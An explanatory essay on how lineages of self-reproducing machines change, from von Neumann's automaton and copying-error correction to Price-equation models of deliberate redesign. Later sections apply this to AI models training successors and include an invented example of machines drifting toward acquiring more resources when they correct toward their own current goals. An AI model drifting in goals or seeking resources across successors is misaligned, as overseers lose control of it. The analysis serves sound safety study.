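# Copying errors and deliberate redesign as sources of change in machines that build their successors

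## What a successor inherits, and how it comes to differ

A self-reproducing machine builds another of its own kind from the parts or materials around it. Mathematicians began to work out the theory in the 1940s, and programmers ran the first simple software versions in the 1950s. An AI model that helps to train or specify a later model raises some of the same questions, although it does not assemble physical parts. The new machine or model is a successor, and a chain of makers and successors is a lineage.

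Biologists explain change in a lineage by mutation and natural selection. Copies go slightly wrong, and some of the altered organisms leave more offspring than others. A machine that builds its successor may also be able to change the design on purpose. Following one machine as it builds a successor makes it easier to judge how much of the biological account still applies.

A workshop robot might build a second robot from a file that gives the length of the arm as 64 centimetres. If a memory fault flips one binary digit, the second robot could have an arm of 65 centimetres, or of 192, depending on which digit flipped. This is a copying error, an unintended difference between the successor and the design it was meant to reproduce. If the memory works perfectly but the first robot changes the figure to 80 because it expects a longer arm to reach more shelves, the change is a directed redesign.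 The longer arm also bends more under load, so the second robot sets its screws slightly crooked, which is an unintended side effect of the redesign. Similarly, retraining an AI model to improve its programming could also shift its learned goals, meaning the aims or dispositions that a system picks up in training and that no one wrote out for it.

Copying errors and side effects are both unwanted, but they need different remedies. Error correction is any method that detects or repairs a departure from a stored reference, such as a checksum. It will catch the flipped digit but not the crooked screws, because the second robot's file matches the new design exactly.

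### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine reproduction in a 1948 talk, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks edited the lectures, which were published after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann started by asking how living organisms could have descended from much simpler ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and it seems that any maker must contain a full description of its product plus the rules for building it, so complexity ought to fall with each generation.

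His solution, on paper, is a machine floating in a reservoir of elementary parts of about a dozen kinds: girders, muscle-like pieces that contract, switches, devices that weld and cut. It has three working components and a stored description. The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X and builds X from the floating parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, takes a description and duplicates it. The controller, C, only starts the other two at the right moments, ties things together and cuts them loose. The description, written φ(X), is a chain of girders in which a side piece stands for a 1 and a gap for a 0. To make the machine reproduce, von Neumann lets X be A + B + C itself:

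1. The parent begins as (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. C starts B, which turns the one description into three.
3. C starts A, which uses up one of the three to build a new A + B + C.
4. C attaches another to the new machine and cuts it loose. The last stays with the parent.

Two complete machines now float in the reservoir. In von Neumann's own version, B made only two copies, which left the parent without a description. Burks pointed out in an editorial note that making a third copy solves this problem.

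In step 2 the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, and in step 3 the constructor follows it as instructions. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, calls these the description's passive and active roles. Copying the description avoids an infinite regress. If the constructor had to build the successor's description from instructions, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, their history of these machines, treat this double use as the fundamental point of the design. The description is also easier to copy than the machine because it is a chain, whereas the machine's parts connect in every direction and a copier would struggle to keep track of the ones it had already listed.

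Von Neumann then added a fourth component, D, which can be any machine and plays no part in reproduction. He considered what a random change to a single element would do, and the result depends on where the change occurs.

| Where one element changes | What the machine then builds | Do descendants inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C in the machine itself | Usually no complete offspring | No |
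| D in the machine itself | Normal offspring, since A builds their D from the description | No |
| The description of A, B or C | Offspring that cannot reproduce | No, the line stops |
| The description of D | Offspring with a changed D and a matching description | Yes |

A robot's successors don't inherit a dent in its arm, but a changed line in the description file passes to every later generation, provided that the change leaves the reproductive parts working. Rocha states, without exceptions, that changes to the description are heritable and changes to the machine are not. The design seems to allow one exception: if damage to the copier left it running but made it miscopy the same line each time, the descendants would inherit the effect through the description.

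The scheme also resolves the puzzle about complexity. The constructor builds whatever its description specifies, so a more complicated product simply needs a longer description. Von Neumann thought that below some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, machines could make only simpler machines, and that above it a lineage could become more complex without limit. The scheme leaves open where a better description comes from. Von Neumann used "mutation" to mean random changes, and his controller cannot invent anything. But the scheme allows D to be any machine, including one that edits the description before B copies it. Descendants would then inherit a deliberate edit just as they inherit a beneficial random change, because changes to the description are the only heritable ones.

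Taylor and Dorin note that von Neumann set aside fuel and energy and gave his machine no way to maintain itself, so outside damage would soon stop it. Trained AI models fit his scheme awkwardly because the machine and its description are nearly the same object. A neural network runs on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and engineers copy those same weights to copy the network. Whatever training leaves in the weights, wanted or not, therefore goes into every copy.

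### Lewontin's three conditions

For heritable change to become evolution by natural selection, something must also make some variants more numerous than others. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. Lewontin wrote that the population will change while these conditions hold.

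Lewontin's third condition, that fitness be heritable, turned out to be slightly too strong, because only the trait has to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a generation in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproductive success. Lewontin's later wording requires only that offspring resemble their parents.

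Lewontin states explicitly that inheritance may run through genes, other material in the cell or culture, and that natural selection does not require competition for scarce food. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo natural selection if one divides faster. He requires variation but places no condition on its origin, so a robot with an 80-centimetre arm is a variant whether a fault or an engineer lengthened the arm. Some later authors require the variation to be random, but Godfrey-Smith does not, and philosophers still disagree about this requirement.

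For machines, Lewontin's second condition requires a selector, something that determines which variants get copied or built upon. It may be a person, a company, a market, another machine or the physical environment. A factory owner who scraps the slow robots and orders more of the fast ones meets the condition, just as a drought does.

Redesign is more likely to undermine heredity than variation. For heredity, Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. A maker that edits a few lines of a long file easily meets this condition, but one that designs each successor from scratch may not. Selection among makers that fail it would have little lasting effect, because their successors would not inherit whatever made the makers succeed.

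### What "random" means

Biologists call a mutation random when its consequences for the organism have no direct influence on the chemistry that produces it, as Greenspan and Kukan (2024) explain in *Historical Highlight*. A useful mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, in which a random event has no cause or is one of several equally likely outcomes. Every mutation has a physical cause, and some can be far more common than others.

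The classic evidence comes from an experiment Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943, using *E. coli* bacteria and a virus that kills them. If contact with the virus made a few cells resistant, separate cultures should contain roughly similar numbers of survivors. If resistance arose by chance while the cultures were growing, a culture in which it arose early should contain hundreds of resistant cells, and most of the others few or none. The variance in the number of resistant cells ranged from 40.8 to 3,498 between separate cultures, compared with 3.8 to 27 between samples from a single culture. Luria and Delbrück concluded that the mutations came first and that the virus only killed the cells without them.

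The Luria-Delbrück experiment supports a weaker conclusion than textbooks often draw from it. *Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues, 2017) compares three models against the 1943 counts: mutation only before contact with the virus, mutation only on contact, and a mixture. The counts rule out mutation only on contact but cannot separate the other two. For one set of 100 cultures, the best fit was a mixture, with a chance of about 1.8 in a billion of a spontaneous mutation at each division and 0.4 in a billion of an induced mutation in each exposed cell, but the purely spontaneous model fit almost as well. Luria and Delbrück claimed only that their result held for their strain and their virus. They had to infer the origin of the mutations from statistics because nobody could watch one happen. With machines, an investigator who has the old file, the new file and a record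 of who edited it can often see directly how a change arose.

Random mutations need not occur at a steady rate. Bacteria under stress switch to an error-prone way of repairing DNA, which raises their mutation rate. In the late 1980s John Cairns and colleagues proposed that starving bacteria given only lactose to eat produced specifically the mutations that let them digest it. Later experiments found that starvation raises the mutation rate but does not target the genes that would help. *What is mutation?*, a review of this research, suggests that such regulated mutation may be the rule from bacteria to humans. Even so, the need for a mutation does not determine which mutations occur. Similarly, a robot that copied its files less carefully whenever business was bad would make more copying errors at those times, but it would not be deliberately redesigning its successor.

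### Acquired traits

In an older theory, the content of a change does respond to need. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck argued in 1809 that animals change their bodies through use and that their offspring inherit the improvement. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, restate the idea as three criteria that a modern geneticist can check: something in the environment causes a heritable change, the change falls on particular, relevant genes, and it adapts the organism to whatever caused it. In the Darwinian scheme, by contrast, useful variation arises by chance, and the environment only favours some of it.

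Koonin and Wolf found real cases that meet all three criteria. Many bacteria carry a defence called CRISPR-Cas, which inserts a fragment of an invading virus's DNA into the bacterium's genome and uses it to recognise and destroy that virus. The bacterium's descendants inherit the fragment and the resistance. The strain that Luria and Delbrück used lacked a working version, which is part of why their results were so clear. Mutation under stress meets the first and third criteria but meets the second only partly or not at all, and Koonin and Wolf call it quasi-Lamarckian. They conclude that the Darwinian and Lamarckian schemes are the ends of a continuum.

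Cases at the Lamarckian end are rare in nature because they need a route from experience back into the description, and most organisms have no general one. Von Neumann's automaton has none at all. He considered a tool that would inspect a finished object and work out its description, but dropped it because starting from the description was simpler. An engineer provides the missing route when she watches the robot fail to reach a shelf, works out why, and rewrites the line that gives the length of the arm.

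Her edit looks Lamarckian if the criteria are read literally: a problem in use prompted it, it changes the relevant line, and it is meant to solve that problem. Koonin and Wolf were wary of applying the term to deliberate changes like this. When Juergen Brosius, who reviewed their paper, suggested that genetic engineering would bring humans very close to Lamarckism, they replied that artificial methods would be "qualitatively distinct from naturally evolved mechanisms". They had a point, because a designer can act on a forecast before any problem has arisen, and can be wrong. Directed redesign is change that someone expects to work, which is a weaker property than Koonin and Wolf's third criterion, so selection still has a large role in determining which changes last.

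The crooked screws were a side effect of a deliberate change, but their own usefulness or harm had no part in producing them, so they are random variation by the biologists' definition. Because of such side effects, a lineage could accumulate differences that nobody chose, even with perfect copying and a careful designer at every step.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argue that engineers could build replicators unable to evolve by giving up the universal constructor and keeping the design too brittle to survive a mutation. The proposal addresses copying errors but does not prevent a human or machine from deliberately writing a different design.

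When most of the change in a lineage comes from redesign, three questions need answers. Does selection act on design decisions and learned goals as it does on mutations in organisms? Is change much faster when makers don't have to wait for a useful copying error? And can anyone prevent change, given that error correction compares each successor with a design its maker can replace?

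## Calculations of copying error and how far machines can suppress it

How well error correction can keep a lineage from changing depends partly on how often copying goes wrong, and the best-known figures come from living cells. The enzyme that copies DNA inserts a wrong base about once in every 10,000 to 100,000, according to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on reliability in self-replicating machines. The enzyme then backs up and cuts out most of its mistakes, which lowers the rate about a hundredfold. A separate repair system scans the new strand, leaving one error in every 1 to 10 billion bases each time a cell divides. Human cells divide many times between one generation and the next, so the rate from parent to child is higher, at about one in 100 million bases. Most RNA viruses do not proofread, and they miscopy between one base in 10,000 and one in a million.

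Digital hardware does not always copy more accurately than DNA. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019), a plan for controlling self-replicating factories on the Moon, gives 10⁻⁶ errors per bit as typical for spacecraft, a hundred times its figure for human DNA. Ellery and Eiben call 10⁻⁹ routine but would like 10⁻¹⁵, because the total across a million machines would then be only 10⁻⁹. Hard disk makers usually specify no more than one unrecoverable error per 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ bits read. Working memory makes errors more often than its users notice. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009), a study of Google's servers, found that more than 8% of memory modules had at least one error a year.

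### How long a design can be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much error a self-copying design can tolerate. Suppose a design is L symbols long and the copier gets each symbol wrong with probability u, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Suppose also that the working design leaves s times as many copies as its defective variants. In each generation, the number of perfect copies then changes, relative to the variants, by a factor of s × e^(−uL). The design lasts only while this factor is above 1, which means

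L < ln(s) / u

Above that length, errors arise faster than selection removes them, and the population drifts into a mass of variants that no longer work. Eigen's name for this was the error catastrophe. Doubling the length of a design halves the error rate it can stand. With an advantage of s = 2, the limits are:

| What does the copying | Errors per symbol | Longest design that lasts |
|---|---|---|
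| DNA enzyme with no correction | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 7,000 to 70,000 bases |
| RNA virus | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 7,000 to 700,000 bases |
| Humans, parent to child | 10⁻⁸ | 70 million bases |
| A good digital store | 10⁻¹⁵ | 700 trillion bits |

RNA viruses have genomes of roughly 10,000 bases, so the most error-prone of them are close to their limit. The formula counts only the symbols whose alteration does harm. The human genome would be more than forty times too long if all 3 billion of its bases counted, but Ellery and Eiben treat just 3% of them as active. Those 90 million bases would pick up about 0.9 errors per generation, which selection can remove fast enough if s is above about 2.5. Eigen's model also leaves out sexual reproduction, which lets selection discard several harmful mutations at once, so the formula is a guide only to orders of magnitude.

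A copying error rate below Eigen's limit preserves a design but does not stop it from evolving. RNA viruses remain viable and still evolve quickly, because every generation contains mutants for selection to act on. Keeping a lineage of machines unchanged requires an error rate far below that limit, low enough that mutants hardly ever appear.

### Checksums, redundant codes and encryption

A machine whose design fills a file of 10¹³ bits (1.25 terabytes) and whose copier makes 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit would average 0.01 errors per copy, so about 1% of copies would contain an error. In a chain of 100 unchecked copies, the chance of at least one error would be 63%. By comparison, a copy of the human genome picks up about 30 new mutations in a generation (3 × 10⁹ bases at 10⁻⁸ each), and the chance of it picking up none would be about one in ten trillion.

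The machine can cut its error rate far below 1% by checking each copy with a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string, here of 256 bits. Changing even one bit of the file changes the string unpredictably. The machine stores the hash of the original, computes the hash of each copy and discards any copy whose hash doesn't match, so it has to repeat about one copy in a hundred. A corrupted copy passes only if its hash happens to match, which has a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Since only about one copy in a hundred is corrupted, an undetected error should occur about once in 10⁷⁹ copies.

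A hash detects damage but cannot repair it, so it doesn't help if the original has decayed too. To repair damage, the machine needs a redundant code, which adds extra symbols so that valid messages differ from each other in many places. If any two valid messages differ in at least d places, a decoder can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, by choosing the nearest valid message. The simplest such code stores everything three times and takes a majority vote. Spacecraft use a Reed-Solomon code that needs much less extra data. It adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in each 255-symbol block. If one symbol in a thousand went wrong at random, more than 16 errors would fall in the same block only about once in 10²⁵ blocks.

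Ellery (2024) uses such figures in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* to support the claim that coding can suppress mutation "to any arbitrary degree". Ellery argues that a cell has to spend energy cutting out and replacing a damaged base, while a computer only has to flip a bit back. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but memory errors often aren't, because a worn module can fail repeatedly in the same place. Engineers deal with clustered errors by interleaving, which scatters neighbouring symbols across different blocks, but interleaving can't protect a file if the decoder itself is faulty.

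Encryption instead ensures that a damaged design cannot function. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, suggested that builders of self-copying nanodevices encrypt the instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. An ordinary mutation changes one part of an organism slightly and occasionally improves it, but an error in the encrypted instructions would leave no working variant for selection to act on.

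### Whether nanodevices would evolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the Foresight proposal in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) as part of his case against the claim that evolution follows automatically wherever competitors with heritable traits share limited resources. He used an equation by the geneticist George Price to work out how much selection there would be. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. Covariance measures how far two things vary together, and it is small if either of them hardly varies. A trait could therefore predict reproduction perfectly and still barely spread if all the machines reproduced at nearly the same rate.

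Yudkowsky imagined a nanodevice with encrypted instructions that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a variant that needs one carbon atom fewer and takes 999.99999 seconds. The variant would need about 100 million generations to double its numbers relative to the others. There would never be that many, because devices that kept doubling from a single ancestor would use up every atom in the observable universe within 270 generations. After that, new devices could appear only where old ones had broken down. Diamond machinery breaks down so slowly that Yudkowsky suggested less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

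He argued that companies don't evolve much either, because a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely and the effects of selection fade within a few generations. The complicated features of companies come mostly from people, whose designs take thousands of bits to specify, while bankruptcy contributes a handful by removing the failures.

One commenter under the post pointed out that although Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for evolving complex new structures, a dangerous change need not be complex. For example, devices might copy themselves until a separate braking circuit stops them, and a mutation in one device's code could leave its offspring without a working brake. Selection would then have to act only once. If a million devices have stopped and a single mutant line keeps doubling every 1,000 seconds, the mutants will outnumber the rest after 20 doublings, in under six hours.

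I don't think this section should give a general verdict on whether machines "evolve", because one half of Yudkowsky's argument holds up better here than the other.

His point about small differences fails, because the difference between a line that stops reproducing and one that doesn't is as large as a difference between lines can be. His point about accurate copying still holds, because with encrypted instructions nearly every such mutation would produce a machine that doesn't work. Physical damage to one device's brake would also do less harm than the mutation. The damaged device would keep making offspring, but it would build their brakes from intact instructions, so the excess would grow linearly instead of exponentially.

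The objection does show where extra protection should go. Ellery suggests stronger coding for critical instructions, such as the number of offspring. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) adds a physical counter, modelled on the DNA caps that shorten when human cells divide. Each machine's memory has a tail of blank cells. The machine removes one cell before it reproduces, its offspring start with the shortened tail, and replication ends when the tail runs out. Thirteen rounds with two offspring each would hold the population to roughly 1.5 million. But making two offspring per round requires a second counting loop, and Ellery concedes that a fault in this loop could cause runaway copying, as in cancer.

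### Defects that copy themselves

All these methods protect the instructions, but some defects can pass from maker to successor without changing the instructions. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who pointed out that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arm more likely to build other arms with the same error. Yudkowsky compared such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold while the DNA stays the same.

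The workshop robot could easily do this if it used its own arm as the gauge for cutting new ones. If its arm were a millimetre short, every successor's arm would be too, even though the design file would still give the right length and pass every checksum. Von Neumann's rule that only changes to the stored description are heritable assumes that the constructor builds exactly what the description specifies.

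A self-copying defect is heritable, but it can drive evolution only if it leaves the machine able to reproduce, affects how fast the machine reproduces, and comes in several versions that each copy reliably. Yudkowsky doubted that prion-like defects in nanodevices would affect reproduction much. His doubt is more convincing for devices built atom by atom, where an atom is either in place or missing, than for a workshop robot, whose measurements can drift by any amount.

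The remedy is to measure successors against something the maker did not build. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* takes its example from the science of measurement, where laboratories check each instrument against a better one. This chain would never end without a physical constant, such as the speed of light, which defines the metre. A robot that measured arms with light instead of its own arm would stop passing on the missing millimetre, although it would still have to build the measuring instrument correctly.

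To support their case for brittle designs, Freitas and Merkle quote Yudkowsky's argument that organisms can evolve easily because they are products of evolution, which proceeds by small workable steps, whereas an engineer can jump to a design that any small change would break. Yudkowsky therefore proposed an audit to check whether any of the mutations a replicator is likely to suffer would produce another working design. Such an audit depends on its list of likely mutations, and one that considered only flipped bits would miss the short arm.

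### Faulty checkers and silent faults

Any device that checks for errors can itself go wrong. Von Neumann took up this problem in work published in 1956, asking whether reliable machines could consist of unreliable parts. Suppose three components do the same calculation, each fails with probability ε, and a perfect voter takes the majority answer. The answer is wrong only if at least two components fail, which has a probability of about 3ε². With ε at one in a thousand, the vote is wrong about 3 times in a million. Voting again among three such groups lowers this to about 3 in 100 billion. More generally, if each level turns an error rate of ε into cε², then k levels give

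ε_k = (1/c) × (cε)^(2^k)

which shrinks extremely fast if cε is below 1. If cε is above 1, extra levels make matters worse.

The components that take the majority vote can also fail. Von Neumann therefore duplicated them too, and carried each value on a bundle of wires so that it did not depend on any single wire. A machine that reduces the bundle to one yes-or-no answer is still only as reliable as the component that delivers that answer. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 study by Sterpone and Violante of triple voting on reprogrammable chips, in which up to 13% of radiation-induced faults could escape the vote because radiation could also corrupt the memory that configured the circuits.

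Biology has the same weakness. A cell's genes also encode its repair machinery, and when mutations disable the mismatch-repair genes, the mutation rate rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold, as Ellery notes in discussing cancer. This is dangerous because the cell survives the loss. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post distinguished checksums from encryption on the same grounds. A nanodevice with a corrupted checksum routine might keep copying and accept every later mutation, whereas one with a corrupted decryption routine could not read its instructions at all. Another commenter doubted that builders would accept encryption, since an encrypted device has to keep decrypting its instructions and cannot adapt to new threats.

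A checksum can't catch an error that a processor makes before the checksum is computed, because the checksum will match the wrong result. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta, describes a processor core that gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ but got 1.1⁵² right. The error raised no alarm and made files disappear from a database. In *Cores That Don't Count*, published the same year, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few such cores in every several thousand machines. One core made encryption errors that it exactly reversed when decrypting, so the data came out correct on that core but as gibberish when other machines decrypted it.

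This matters for AI models because training produces new weights, which can't be checked against an earlier correct version. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models attributed 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to silent data corruption, and that count includes only the cases engineers noticed. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues compared models trained on healthy machines with models trained on faulty ones withdrawn from a cloud provider's fleet. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but some runs still ended with different weights, and in some the training loss spiked.

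Engineers can catch these faults by repeating a calculation on different hardware, if the software makes the calculation exactly repeatable. Repeating an entire training run would double the computation. Checking only samples takes less but misses some faults. The remaining differences are random variation in the biologists' sense.

### Kowald's argument about interstellar probes

The most pessimistic calculation about copying error concerns spacecraft. A probe that landed on an asteroid, built copies of itself and sent them on to other stars could in principle spread across the Galaxy in a few million years, yet nobody has found one in the solar system. In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?* (2015), Axel Kowald, who studies ageing, proposes that copying errors build up over generations of probes until the lineage fails. He borrowed the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes, which build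 a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so inaccurate ribosomes could build still less accurate ones until the cell failed.

His model gives each generation of probes a level of function S(n) = qⁿ, where q is the share of function that survives one replication. Replication takes longer as function declines:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the level at which it stops altogether. Kowald sets q at 0.95, S_d at 0.1 and the first replication time at 500 years, which makes k equal to 425. The lineage then dies out after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light years.

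Ellery replied in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that error-correcting codes can make replication as accurate as anyone likes. This misses Kowald's point because it treats the faults he describes as mutations in stored data. Those faults occur in cutting, welding and soldering, and Kowald states that they build up "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers.

A better answer, which Kowald acknowledges in his own paper, is that errors stop building up and settle at a stable level when copying is above a critical accuracy. He notes that living cells normally work in this range. His model excludes this possibility because each probe inherits its maker's entire loss of function and then loses another 5%. If measurement and testing removed half of the inherited loss (on a logarithmic scale) in each generation, function would settle at about 90% and the lineage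 could continue indefinitely.

He therefore relies on an economic argument that designers with limited lifespans would want results soon, and would accept less accurate probes because these are quicker to build. But he draws the curve relating accuracy to building time without data, so its fastest point could lie on either side of the critical accuracy. The explanation also has to hold for every civilisation, since a single civilisation's durable probes would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

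Ellery is also too optimistic in calculating that copying has to stay accurate for only 23 generations, by which time repeated multiplication would have produced enough probes for every star. That figure ignores distance, since crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of 5 light years would take about 20,000 generations. Error-correcting codes could preserve a file over that many copies, but the machinery would need equally durable physical checks. A contributor to Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) suspects that the harder limits are ageing materials and the difficulty of making every part from local ore, which better codes would not solve.

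### Change that error correction does not cover

Ellery and Eiben's plan for the Moon includes several safeguards besides error-correcting codes. Two are kill switches that work by withholding supplies the factories would need. One supply is sodium and chlorine from Earth, and the other is metals such as tungsten and nickel from a central store at the lunar south pole. The machines could receive messages but not send them to each other. The plan also fixes the weights of the machines' neural networks before the machines are built, so that they cannot learn while they work.

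The weights need to be fixed because the machines can change through learning as well as through copying errors. A machine that learns writes new values into its memory, and an error-correcting code protects those values like any other data. Freitas and Merkle likewise warn that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more varied sources and pass more of it to their offspring. Ellery and Eiben admit that the ban on learning has a practical drawback. No two of their analogue circuits would be exactly alike, and tuning each one means adjusting the weights they want to keep fixed.

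They write that coding would slow evolution but not halt it, because a large enough population will eventually produce a copying error. They doubt that anyone can fully control learning and evolution, and they consider partial control more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

Ellery later argued that a machine could escape its programming only if it could inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs. He thought engineers could easily withhold these abilities, for example by storing the networks in read-only memory. But he also says in the same paper that interstellar probes must adapt to unfamiliar star systems, which implies learning or evolution, and that their owners could update them by broadcasting new designs for them to install. A probe's error-correcting codes will preserve a newly installed design as faithfully as they did the old one.

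## The mathematics of selection when each machine redesigns its successor

Error-correcting codes make copying errors rare, but they put no limit on how far a maker can move a design on purpose. The Price equation covers both kinds of change. Yudkowsky applied it to nanodevices in its simplest form, which assumes that successors match their makers on average. The full equation drops that assumption:

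Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in one maker, w is the number of successors that maker leaves, and δ is the average change in the trait from that maker to its successors. A bar means the average over all makers, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from makers to successors. The first term, the covariance between w and z, measures selection. The second, the transmission term, is the average of δ weighted by each maker's number of successors.

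Suppose one robot has a 64-centimetre arm and leaves one successor, while another has an 80-centimetre arm and leaves three. The makers' average arm length is 72 centimetres. If all four successors are exact copies, their average is 76, and the whole rise of 4 comes from the first term. But suppose the second robot finds that its arm bends too much and gives its successors arms 8 centimetres shorter. This change affects three of the four successors, so the second term is −6, and the average falls to 70 even though the longer-armed robot left more successors.

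Biologists can usually ignore the second term. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains that DNA copies faithfully and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness, so the changes from parent to offspring average out to roughly zero. People who learn from each other, however, change what they learn in consistent directions. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes. In the third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot enough surprising notes to outweigh that preference. Songs became simpler in all three, and the graphs of average unpredictability look almost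 identical, although selection favoured simple songs in the first version, was absent in the second and favoured elaborate songs in the third.

If the machines in a lineage became steadily more interested in acquiring resources, the average alone would not show whether selection or redesign caused the change. Telling them apart requires a record of which machine built which and what each maker changed. The equation also assumes that influence runs only from maker to successor. Nettle doubts that it applies where people keep revising each other's ideas, and two AI models that trained on each other's output would raise the same difficulty.

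The equation does not determine which term is larger. *Price's equation made clear* describes the second as a container for everything other than selection. Copying errors contribute to the first term by making machines differ slightly, but add almost nothing to the second unless they tend in one direction. Redesign can make machines differ greatly, and because makers choose their changes, it can also make the second term large.

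### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let z be the share of its effort that a machine spends on acquiring resources such as money, electricity or computing time, and let z̄ be the average share. Suppose a machine's number of successors, divided by the average number, is 1 + (z − z̄). If the average share is 30%, a machine that spends 35% leaves 5% more successors than average. The first term of the equation then equals the variance of z, which is the square of its standard deviation.

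If copying errors are the only source of difference and the standard deviation is 10⁻⁶, selection raises the average by 10⁻¹² per generation, so an increase of one percentage point would take 10 billion generations. If redesign raises the standard deviation to 0.05, the average rises by 0.0025 per generation, and the same increase takes four generations. The gain per generation is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation 50,000 times as large makes change 2.5 billion times as fast.

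This can happen even if none of the makers wants more resources. They may have redesigned their successors for unrelated reasons and shifted z in both directions as a side effect. If each did want more and raised z by 0.01 in its successors, the second term would add four times as much as selection does.

Carrying the calculation over many generations requires an assumption about the spread of the trait. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that the Price equation tracks only averages, so it can't be repeated from one generation to the next without the trait's full distribution. The calculation here assumes that the standard deviation stays at 0.05. While nobody corrects anything, a little new redesign would be enough to keep it there, because selection this weak removes only about a quarter of 1% of the variance per generation (for a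 bell-shaped distribution).

Now let each maker compare its own z with a fixed target z* and build successors that close half the gap. If z* is 0.30, a maker at 0.40 builds successors at 0.35. This correction also halves the spread, so suppose that side effects, as likely to raise z as to lower it, bring the standard deviation back up to 0.05. Selection moves the average from z̄ to z̄ + 0.0025, and the correction then moves it halfway to z*. The average stops changing when

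z̄ = ½(z̄ + 0.0025) + ½z*

which gives z̄ = z* + 0.0025. The lineage settles at 0.3025 and stays there, however many generations follow. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats equilibria of this general kind, in which selection and transmission pull in opposite directions and cancel.

Weaker corrections also stop the rise, but later. If makers close a fraction c of the gap, the average settles above the target by the variance times (1 − c)/c. Closing a tenth of the gap leaves the average 0.0225 too high, which might be tolerable. Closing a hundredth leaves it about 0.25 too high, so machines meant to spend 30% of their effort on resources would spend 55%.

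The amount of selection at such a balance depends partly on how it is measured. In the standard form of the Price equation, selection adds 0.0025 per generation and transmission removes 0.0025. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses an alternative that uses the covariance between a maker's success and its successors' trait, measured after any correction. In that version, selection adds 0.00125 and transmission removes 0.00125. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers it because it puts every effect of reproductive success in the selection term. Both versions give the same total change, so a claim that selection explains a particular fraction of a change means little unless the version is specified.

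If each maker instead takes its own current goals as the target, the gap is zero whatever those goals are, and the correction does nothing. The average then keeps rising, by at least 0.0025 per generation. It would probably rise faster, because the side effects that the correction used to shrink now accumulate and widen the spread. With side effects of the same size as before, the average would rise by about 0.11 in ten generations instead of 0.025.

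A single lineage would wander even without selection. The side effects in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.043 per generation, so after 25 generations a lineage with no fixed target would typically be about 0.2 above or below where it started.

The example assumes that machines that seek resources leave more successors, but the selector could reverse this. If a company scrapped such machines, the covariance would become negative and the average would fall. The rate would still depend on how much the machines differ, and if the company's preferences changed, nothing would keep a lineage without a fixed target from changing too.

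### How much of a design selection supplies

Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that people supply thousands of bits of a company's design, and bankruptcy only a handful. This suggests that selection should matter less as designers do more. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking the best of 1,000 candidate designs supplies about 10 bits. If a tenth of companies fail in a given period, a company's survival supplies only about 0.15 bits.

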